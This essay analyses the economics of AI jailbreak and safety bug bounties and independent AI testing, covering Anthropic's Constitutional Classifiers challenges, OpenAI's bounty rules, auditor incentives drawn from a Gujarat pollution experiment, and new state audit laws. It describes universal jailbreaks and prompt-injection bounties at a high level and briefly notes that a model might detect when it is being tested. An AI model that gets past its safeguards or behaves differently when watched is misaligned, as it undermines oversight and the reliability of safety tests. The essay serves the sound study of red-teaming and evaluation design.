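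OpenAI gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. That figure includes every bonus, and without them the reward would be $30,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, and the totals imply another 1.15 for the most loyal researchers. The increase covers security flaws, so it doesn't change what OpenAI pays for a jailbreak.

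TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google offers a maximum bounty of $30,000, presumably including bonuses, and had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws in about two years. If that total counts the same things as the $50,000 from the first year, Google paid nearly all of the money in the second.

### Anthropic's two tests of the same defence

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two bounties on versions of one defence, with different results. The first offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype, answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

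Anthropic opened that version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. There may have been more participants, because Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first question. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did so in the last two. One team used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two each relied on several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

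Two days after the start, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first team to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It then chose to also pay the other two teams, which brought the total to $55,000. That is about $15 for each hour of searching, or $8 if the unsuccessful hours on the prototype are included, though almost everyone who searched earned nothing.

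An automated grader, also based on Claude, decided whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of results, and it regraded the work of two participants who had failed only the last level. Participants learned immediately whether an answer had passed, which made the challenge easier than a real attack, where a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defence.

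### When a search is worth the researcher's time

A researcher who cares only about money should take part if

p × R > w × h,

where p is the chance of payment, R the reward, w the value of an hour of her time and h the number of hours she expects to spend. A 5% chance at $50,000 is worth $2,500, which pays for 25 hours at $100 an hour. If the search takes 40 hours, she loses $1,500 on average.

The chance of payment is usually lower than the chance of finding something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first universal jailbreak that answered all five of its questions, so anyone who came second could hope only for a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. The July announcement doesn't specify whether the first-finder rule still applies at $50,000. Suppose it does, and N equally skilled researchers each have a chance q of finding a universal jailbreak. Somebody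 wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and each researcher has an equal share of that:

p = (1 − (1 − q)^N) / N.

If each researcher has a 5% chance of success, one who competes against 19 others has a 3.2% chance of being paid. Against 99 others, her chance falls to 1%, and her expected payment covers only five hours of work.

Duplicates further lower a researcher's chance of being paid. She can't check whether somebody has already reported her jailbreak, because participants in the private programmes promise to keep their findings confidential. Developers can also interpret "duplicate" broadly. Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its separate security bounty reward only the first reproducible report. For one class of flaw in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic also warns that it will probably close reports as duplicates if it is already working on a repair that would fix them, so a researcher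 could be the first to find such a flaw and still earn nothing.

The developer then has to accept the finding. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale, using criteria that it alone applies. The next table applies these rules one at a time to a $50,000 reward, with invented figures for the last two rates.

| Rule | Chance of payment | Expected reward | Hours covered at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
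| Every finder receives $50,000 | 5% | $2,500 | 25 |
| Only the first of 20 searchers receives it | 3.2% | $1,604 | 16 |
| A quarter of those first reports are also duplicates of something the developer knew | 2.4% | $1,203 | 12 |
| The developer also rejects 30% of the rest | 1.7% | $842 | 8 |

Discretion can also work in a researcher's favour, as it did for the two extra teams in February 2025. Partial awards could matter even more. A 20% chance of a partial win worth $5,000 would add $1,000 to the expected payout, more than the full reward is worth in the last row. But OpenAI's announcement gives no amounts for partial wins, so researchers can't confidently include them in the decision.

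The February 2025 results suggest that 5% is optimistic for most people. Participants found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, an hour spent searching for a $50,000 reward is worth about $13.50, and the reward would have to be $370,000 to cover $100 an hour. Experts do much better than this average, which includes many hours by beginners. Still, current bounties probably attract mainly people who are unusually skilled, have few better-paid uses for their time, or enjoy the work. Anthropic reduces participants' costs a little by giving those it accepts free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers.

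Bounties provide irregular income even when the average payout is fair. A researcher with a 5% chance of winning each bounty has a slightly better than even chance of earning nothing from 13 of them. Someone who needs a steady income would do better with a testing contract.

### How rewards distort reports

A researcher who expects a higher reward later has a reason to delay reporting a flaw. If she expects the reward to double, waiting earns her more on average as long as there is less than a 50% chance that someone else reports the flaw or the developer fixes it first. In OpenAI's account-takeover example, where the reward rose from $6,500 to $30,000 before bonuses, waiting would have earned her more on average unless that chance exceeded 78%.

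First-finder rules discourage delay by making it risky. OpenAI added a second remedy in November 2026. According to Help Net Security, the new amounts also apply to reports that OpenAI hasn't yet rewarded, and OpenAI pays the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. A researcher paid in mid-October therefore lost nothing by reporting early. The remedy affects behaviour only if researchers expect it, so a standing promise to backdate every increase would be better than backdating one. OpenAI's new loyalty bonuses may encourage delay, however, because they grow as a researcher moves up through five tiers. This gives her a reason to report her minor findings first and save the best one.

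Paying for each report encourages researchers to split findings. Somebody whose hidden instruction works in emails, calendar invitations and web pages might file three reports instead of one. Anthropic's security rules allow only one bounty for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That works when an engineer can point to the faulty code, but with a model nobody may know whether the email and invitation attacks share a cause. Bounties for universal jailbreaks largely avoid this problem, because several narrow jailbreaks don't add up to a universal one. The February 2025 challenge is modest evidence that this can work. Anthropic could separate the universal jailbreak from the two collections of narrow ones, though the borderline case took judgement. For other failures, increasing the reward with the number of situations where an attack works would give researchers less reason to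 split their findings.

OpenAI's 50% rule gives researchers little reason to report rare failures. A prompt injection that works once in 100 attempts doesn't qualify, but an attacker who exposed 100,000 assistants to it would hijack about 1,000 of them. The forum post calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes a rule under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke, so the threshold may be flexible.

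The threshold does save reviewers a lot of work: five tries instead of 300 in the earlier example. Developers could keep most of that saving by asking researchers for a log of, say, 1,000 automated attempts in a test environment and rerunning them by machine. They could then base the reward on how often the failure occurs and how much harm it would do. This would also be fairer to researchers whose attacks are near the threshold, because an attack that works 60% of the time will succeed in fewer than half the runs in about 13% of 20-run checks.

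Language models have made false reports almost free to write. Clubic reports that curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, including AI-generated ones. If a generated report costs 10 cents and a successful one earns $590, sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 5,900 succeeds. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each report, reviewing 5,900 of them costs the programme almost $150,000.

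To deal with machine-written reports, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and closes theoretical or false reports written by a scanner or an AI model. OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for reproducible proof, although Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly present this as a response to machine-written reports. Private programmes can screen applicants, and a bounty with a fixed list of questions can use an automated grader, as Anthropic's challenge did. A developer could also charge a refundable deposit. Even a $5 deposit would make mass submission unprofitable unless about one report in 120 succeeded, but it would also deter some honest researchers. There is little evidence that any of these measures work. Neither Anthropic's rules nor the press reports on OpenAI's increase include figures for false reports before and after a change.

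### Are OpenAI's safety payouts too low?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty for paying so little. According to the post, the programme started in July 2025 and had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, OpenAI's minimum.

The start date seems to be wrong. OpenAI announced the programme as new on 25 March 2026, so the six rewards came in roughly three months, not eleven. A private trial could explain the earlier date, but the launch post doesn't mention one. A few days after the launch, DIGIT reported two rewards averaging $500. The minimum reward is $250, so if the three-month average included those two, the average for all six would be at least $333. The three-month average of $250 therefore probably covers only later rewards, all of which were the minimum.

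Low average rewards also occur outside safety reporting. DIGIT gives an average of $590.95 for recent rewards in OpenAI's security programme, which had by then rewarded 417 findings. Google's first-year total comes to about $360 per report received, or about $2,100 if only the reports that led to changes earned money. Most findings in any bounty are minor, so the average can be low even when serious findings earn generous rewards.

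OpenAI's later increase in rewards for security flaws suggests that the complaint about low pay had some merit. Punto Informatico describes the earlier amounts as rather low compared with those of competitors, and gives the example of researchers who received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. For the safety programme, the data are inconclusive. Six rewards could mean that OpenAI's agents rarely fail, that few people looked for failures, or that OpenAI rejects too many reports. The forum post describes the first explanation as the most likely.

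But if a searcher's time is worth $100 an hour, a guaranteed $250 reward covers only two and a half hours of work, and a 30% chance of that reward covers 45 minutes. A shortage of serious searchers therefore seems at least as likely. The post asks OpenAI to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would help show whether its reviewers are too strict. Publishing the number of reports and an estimate of the hours spent on them would also help show whether enough people are searching seriously.

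### When nobody claims the bounty

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is robust, meaning that it has no universal jailbreak of the kind the bounty covers. The bounty closes and nobody has claimed it. How much more confident should the developer be? Let d be the chance that searchers would have found and reported a universal jailbreak if there was one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is robust is now

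0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 1 / (2 − d).

| Chance that searchers would have found and reported a flaw (d) | Chance that the model is robust, after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

An unclaimed bounty is strong evidence of safety only if people searched hard and well, which is difficult to quantify. Anthropic's prototype is an example. If it was as easy to break as its successor, with one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of searching, the 3,000 hours spent on it would have produced at least one with probability 1 − e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 56%. Finding none would then have raised a 50% belief that the prototype had no universal jailbreak to 69%. But the successor's rate is extremely uncertain because it is based on one jailbreak. Its 95% interval runs from one in about 150,000 hours to one in about 660, so the 56% could be anything from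 2% to 99%.

When testers report no jailbreaks in one system, that is also weak evidence about the next. The updated classifiers did about as well as the prototype in Anthropic's automated tests and blocked over 95% of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, but a team found a universal jailbreak within a week of the public launch. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that is supposed to be more robust, but human testing of the older versions can't establish that it is.

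If a developer sets a low reward, admits few people or rejects failures that are hard to reproduce, fewer researchers will search, and an unclaimed bounty will be very weak evidence that the model is robust. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may also post it on social media or keep it for her own use, leaving the bounty unclaimed even though the model isn't robust. Like a fixed test set, even a well-run bounty provides evidence only about the failures it covers.

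A developer could estimate d, the chance that participants find a universal jailbreak if one exists, by including older models with known universal jailbreaks in the bounty, under names that don't identify them. If participants broke eight out of ten, d would be around 80% for weaknesses of similar difficulty, and receiving no reports of a universal jailbreak in the new model would raise a 50% belief that it has none to 83%. With only ten models, the 95% interval for d would run from 44% to 97%, so the final belief could be anywhere from 64% to 98%. The new model's remaining weaknesses may also be harder to find than the old ones.

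Customers often can't tell whether a bounty has been claimed. Anthropic's participants need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so a customer who hasn't heard of one doesn't know whether nobody succeeded or somebody was paid $35,000. A lack of reported jailbreaks is useful evidence for outsiders only if the developer commits in advance to publishing every result, along with how many people searched and how many hours they spent.

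## Who pays the testers and who controls the results

A developer that runs a bounty decides what to reward, who may take part, which reports count and whether to disclose them. Other ways of paying for tests divide these decisions differently. A tester's independence is easier to assess by asking separately who pays for the test, who chooses the tester, who grants access to the model, who judges the result and who can publish it. Even a well-funded tester needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a tester given full access may have signed away the right to report its findings.

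### Five powers in five arrangements

The table shows who usually holds each power, though individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Pays | Chooses the tester | Grants access | Judges the result | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contract | Developer | Developer | Developer | Tester, by agreed criteria | Developer, unless the contract lets the tester publish |
| Sponsored contest with government judges (Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025) | A government institute and developers | Organisers, who open it to the public | Developers | An AI judge, with appeals to government experts | Organisers |
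| Public institute | Taxpayers | Government | Developer, unless a law compels it | Institute | Institute, within any agreement with the developer |
| Grant-funded evaluator | Foundation or donor | Funder | Developer, unless the model's files are public | Evaluator | Evaluator, within the terms of access |
| Legally required audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Developer | Developer | The law, subject to the developer's security rules | Auditor | Developer, with redactions |

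A developer that chooses the testers and controls publication can mislead customers even if every tester is honest. Suppose it hires five teams of different skill to attack the same model, and they succeed on 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of their attempts. If the developer publishes only the report from the 2% team, every number in it will be true, but customers will think the model is much safer than it is. The developer's payment would have mattered little if someone else had chosen the teams or if all five had been free to publish.

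### Does repeat business make testers lenient?

A tester that depends on repeat business has a financial incentive to find few problems. Suppose a testing firm earns a profit of $100,000 a year from one developer, and each year's contract has a 90% chance of renewal. A renewal then brings ten more years of work on average, worth $1 million in profit. If an honest but harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, it would cost the firm an expected $300,000, or three years' profit.

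A testing firm with a financial reason to report fewer failures can do so without falsifying anything. It can pick cases it expects the model to pass, score ambiguous responses as safe, or stop searching a week early, which also saves money.

Some evidence for this comes from finance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

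One good argument for developer-funded testing is that testers need a reputation for honesty. If a lenient report would earn a firm an extra $300,000, but exposure would cost it $3 million in lost work elsewhere, honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is above 10%. That chance may be realistic for a public model that thousands of other people are attacking, but it is much less realistic for a secret test of an unreleased model, where outsiders see neither the cases nor the responses. Reputation also encourages honesty only if buyers want strict testers, since a reputation for leniency attracts buyers who want a certificate at the lowest price.

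Liability can also keep testers honest if people harmed by a model can sue the firm that carelessly approved it. A 1% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $500,000, more than the $300,000 in the example. But a firm with only $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 unless the law makes it carry insurance. Courts would also need a standard of careful work, which is hard to set for red teaming because a competent team can search for a month and miss an attack that somebody else finds in an hour.

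The most convincing reply is that developers themselves need to know about failures. A developer that must deal with the consequences of a jailbreak has a strong reason to pay for a thorough search, and it gains nothing from a tester who wrongly reports that all is well. This argument holds for private tests early in development, when there is still time to fix what they reveal. It weakens as the release date approaches, and weakens further if the developer plans to advertise the score.

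A developer could pay one firm for each failure it finds, while a second firm, which the developer doesn't choose, grades the finished model for a flat fee. Using one firm for both jobs is cheaper, but that firm would then grade a model it had just helped to repair.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter, and that changing them works, comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

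Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

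With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two roughly equal groups for two years. One group continued as before. For the other, they made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
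- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. In these repeat checks, 56% of readings were within the legal limit, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors had placed 37% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% in the repeat checks. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one just below the limit, because it makes the plant appear compliant without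 looking suspiciously clean.

Under the new system, the gap between reported and remeasured compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system in a survey about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

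The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers suspect that some would fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, for instance, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, even if they expected occasional repeat checks. The researchers found some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years and is weaker than their other evidence.

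About 30% of the plants in each group filed no report in a given year. Adjusting for the kinds of plant that failed to report made little difference to the main findings.

### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful lesson for AI testing is that rules against conflicts of interest can fail completely if the client still chooses the tester. Gujarat required auditors to be qualified, rotated them and could revoke their licences, but they still falsely reported that plants were complying. Paying for accuracy, or at least paying enough to cover the work, should matter in any industry. An honest audit cost nearly twice what plants had been paying, and a government that asks for careful AI tests at the lowest price probably won't get them.

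Repeat checks also work well for fixed test sets. If a firm reports that a model failed 2% of 500 cases, a second firm can run the same cases on the same version with the same judging rule. If the second firm finds a 10% failure rate, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If each report had a 20% chance of being checked, a firm that falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

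They work less well for open-ended red teaming. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get roughly the same result, but a red team that misses a problem that another finds may have made too little effort or just been unlucky.

Planted weaknesses would help check whether red teams report what they find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes what an inspector is supposed to measure and sees whether the inspector reports the change. This is awkward to do with a factory but fairly easy with a model. A third party could train ten hidden weaknesses into a copy of the model and pay the red team partly by how many it finds. The developer would have to provide the copy without telling the red team what was in it. Planted weaknesses might also be easier to find than natural ones.

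Random assignment is harder to apply to AI testing. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were available, and the plants they audited mostly did similar things. If only three firms can test a leading model for biological risks, a developer can guess which firms it might get and give all three other work to keep them friendly. Random assignment among so few firms would need a rule against selling other services to the developers they might test. It would also have to be limited to firms competent to test for the risk in question.

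The Gujarat auditors also had definite limits to measure against, such as 30 milligrams per litre for one water pollutant, whereas no comparable limit exists for how often an AI assistant may obey a hidden instruction. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which is presumably why honest reports led to cleaner plants. If nobody can force an AI model off the market, honest tests might change little beyond its published score.

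Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. Similarly, an AI developer that knows which account belongs to the tester could give that account extra safeguards, or a model might detect the test without the developer's help. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts would reduce the first problem but not the second.

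### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can have too much control over a test even when nobody falsifies a result. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, tests ability rather than safety, but its history is unusually well documented. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI then announced a record score for its o3 model, and around the same time the public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

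Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly.

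Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements that covered the problems themselves, and most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch's explanation changed somewhat as the criticism grew. In its reply under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described contractual limits on what it could say. In its later statement, it added that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true, since Epoch could have mentioned a sponsor without naming it, but the later explanation puts more of the blame on Epoch.

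The reply also referred to a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. According to the later account, Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and it had promised, though only verbally, not to. But outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial interest in a high score, and it had paid for the test, held most of the answers, run its own model on it and controlled when the public learned of the arrangement. Epoch kept the power to publish scores, which is valuable, but readers can't interpret those scores properly without knowing who owns the problems.

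Epoch's remedy of withholding solutions would not work for a red-team test. It protects a hard mathematics problem quite well, because finding the solution is most of the work. In a red-team test case, the right behaviour is usually obvious from the input, so a safety tester with the same kind of sponsor would have to withhold whole cases.

### Testers that also sell training data

A testing company can also earn money from developers for something other than testing. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and ranks their models with its private SEAL tests. They see a clear financial incentive to design tests on which clients do well. They also argue that the rankings could favour clients even if everyone at the company acted in good faith, because the same experts might write the training data and judge the tests.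 A model trained on those experts' answers will tend to write the way they like.

To measure this, the researchers simulated two data companies, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the first company's experts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the second's. Both answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each compare the two copies' responses to 805 new queries.

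| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On the scale Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings, GPT-4o's judgements put its own copy 7 points ahead, and Claude's put its own copy 81 points ahead. Customers who saw only one company's ranking would get very different impressions depending on which company's it was.

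The experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the two copies were equally good, Claude strongly favoured the copy trained on its own answers. But if that copy was much better, Claude judged fairly and GPT-4o was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so they can't show which judge is more biased, although Bansal and Maini suggest that the difference may reflect how the two models judge.

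AI judges are also only a stand-in for human experts, and Bansal and Maini write that they do not see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings. The study suggests only that the problem could occur, even without dishonesty. In safety testing, it might arise if a firm taught a model how to phrase refusals and then scored that model's refusals. It would also arise if a firm sold attacks to developers for training and kept similar ones for its test.

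One proposal is that testers publish a statement of their financial ties to developers and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as banks separate divisions whose interests conflict. Disclosure is easy and worth having, but it doesn't show how much the ties affected a score. A direct check would be to have judges with no connection to the tester or the developer score a random sample of the responses. If they agree with the tester's judges as often on clients' models as on non-clients' models, readers can worry less about the ties.

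### Confidentiality agreements, account bans and safe harbour

A confidentiality agreement can protect the public by keeping a tester from publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons, which would be reckless. It can also protect trade secrets that the tester has no reason to reveal. But the same agreement may keep the public uninformed by stopping the tester from saying that a jailbreak exists. A contract can easily avoid this by keeping the attack secret while allowing the tester to report what kind of failure it found, how many hours it searched and whether the developer fixed the problem.

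In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules on what evaluators can publish about legally required evaluations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators could not disclose confidential information, such as a model's design and cost, but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. This seems the right default, though a developer could still try to stretch the definition of confidential information to cover an embarrassing result.

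A researcher who tests a model without a contract may lose her account, because sending hundreds of harmful requests makes her look just like a criminal to the developer. The terms of use may also forbid such testing, and she may fear a lawsuit if she publishes. A developer can therefore discourage unwelcome research without intending to, just by enforcing its rules against abuse.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would commit developers not to sue researchers who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep developers from choosing their own critics, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. A follow-up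 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also proposed standard reports for model failures and a way to send each report to every developer it might affect. Sharing reports this way would be useful for prompt injections, which often work on several companies' models.

The strongest objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Advance registration, limits on what researchers may do with harmful output and a right to appeal a suspension would address much of this. A company's promise also binds only that company, so it can't protect a researcher from a prosecutor or from another company whose website she attacked during a test.

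Developers have since allowed some outside testing, such as through OpenAI's public safety bounty and the agreements that let MLCommons submit harmful prompts. Both are narrower than a safe harbour, and the MLCommons agreements don't help a graduate student with an ordinary account.

### Who chooses and pays under the new laws

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate such developers but do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

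The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. These rules prevent the crudest abuses, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor after a year. In Gujarat, the temptation came largely from the prospect of the next contract. "Financial interest" presumably covers things like shares and loans but not the hope of future fees, since otherwise no firm could audit anyone.

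The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, also gave the developer much of the power over access and publication. The auditor would see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to work on site, restrict its notes and bind it to confidentiality. The developer would publish the report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and other sensitive details, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general could ask for the report, but the developer could redact that copy too.

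The audit is also narrow. It covers whether the developer has met its obligations under the act and whether its internal controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). One obligation is to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore approve a developer that tests its models badly, as long as it tests them the way it said it would. The act creates paid work for people who check testing procedures, but doesn't itself fund any new test cases.

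California's AB 1405, enacted on 9 September 2026, sets up a state registry of auditors, and from January 2029 nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering. Registered auditors must avoid any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final version includes only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. If that reflects the full text, the change weakens auditors' independence, because an auditor who hopes for a job with the client next year has much the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes for another contract.

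Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates a system of "independent verification organizations" from 1 January 2027. These must be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Developers don't have to use them, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, sees the two laws as infrastructure for future audit requirements.

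Anthropic's June proposal would go further than the Illinois law in some respects. Developers would have to give an evaluator their most capable models as well as their documents, and the evaluator would publish its own review, stating where it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. But the developer would still hire the evaluator. Neither the proposal nor the Illinois law has an outside body assign the tester and pay it from a common fund, the arrangement tested in Gujarat.

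### Why nobody wants to pay for upkeep

Developers pay for much of the new testing through contracts, bounties and contest prizes. Governments and testing firms also contribute, and private donors sometimes fund the start of a project. For example, Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI.

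The amounts paid are mostly private. Epoch AI doesn't say what OpenAI paid for the 300 problems. Contest organisers announce their prize money, which has reached $300,000, but that is only part of what a contest costs.

Replacing a test's cases every year is harder to fund than creating the first set. In the earlier example of a tester that uses simulated mailboxes at $500 each, the first 1,200 cases cost $600,000, and replacing 1,800 cases a year costs $900,000. Five years of replacement costs $4.5 million, or 88% of the total including the first set. Donors also have less to show for this spending, because it produces a test that looks the same as last year's rather than a new benchmark with a name and a paper.

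Fresh test cases also benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose 20 large customers would each gain $100,000 a year from reliable scores. Together they would gain $2 million, more than twice the $900,000 cost of upkeep, but no single customer would spend that much to gain $100,000, and each would prefer the others to pay. The tester could sell access to the scores, but would then have to withhold them from the small companies and members of the public who also need them.

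Developers can benefit from safety tests without paying for them, which economists call a free-rider problem. The textbook example is a lighthouse, which serves every ship whether or not its owner has paid. Unlike a lighthouse, test cases become less useful the more they are used. The developers who learn the most from a test therefore add the most to the cost of replacing it, but they have no particular reason to pay that cost.

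The obvious remedy is a compulsory levy on developers, paid into a central pool that a public body could use to assign testers and replace cases. If six large developers shared the $900,000 equally, each would pay $150,000 a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the Illinois senate's text. The Gujarat experiment only partly supports this remedy, because the researchers raised the money for its pool, so it doesn't show how willingly companies would pay.

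Voluntary contributions would be easier to arrange, but a developer unhappy with its results could threaten to stop paying. The people running the pool would then have the same reason to be lenient as a contractor who wants another year's work. That threat would be much weaker if developers committed five years of funding before seeing the first result.
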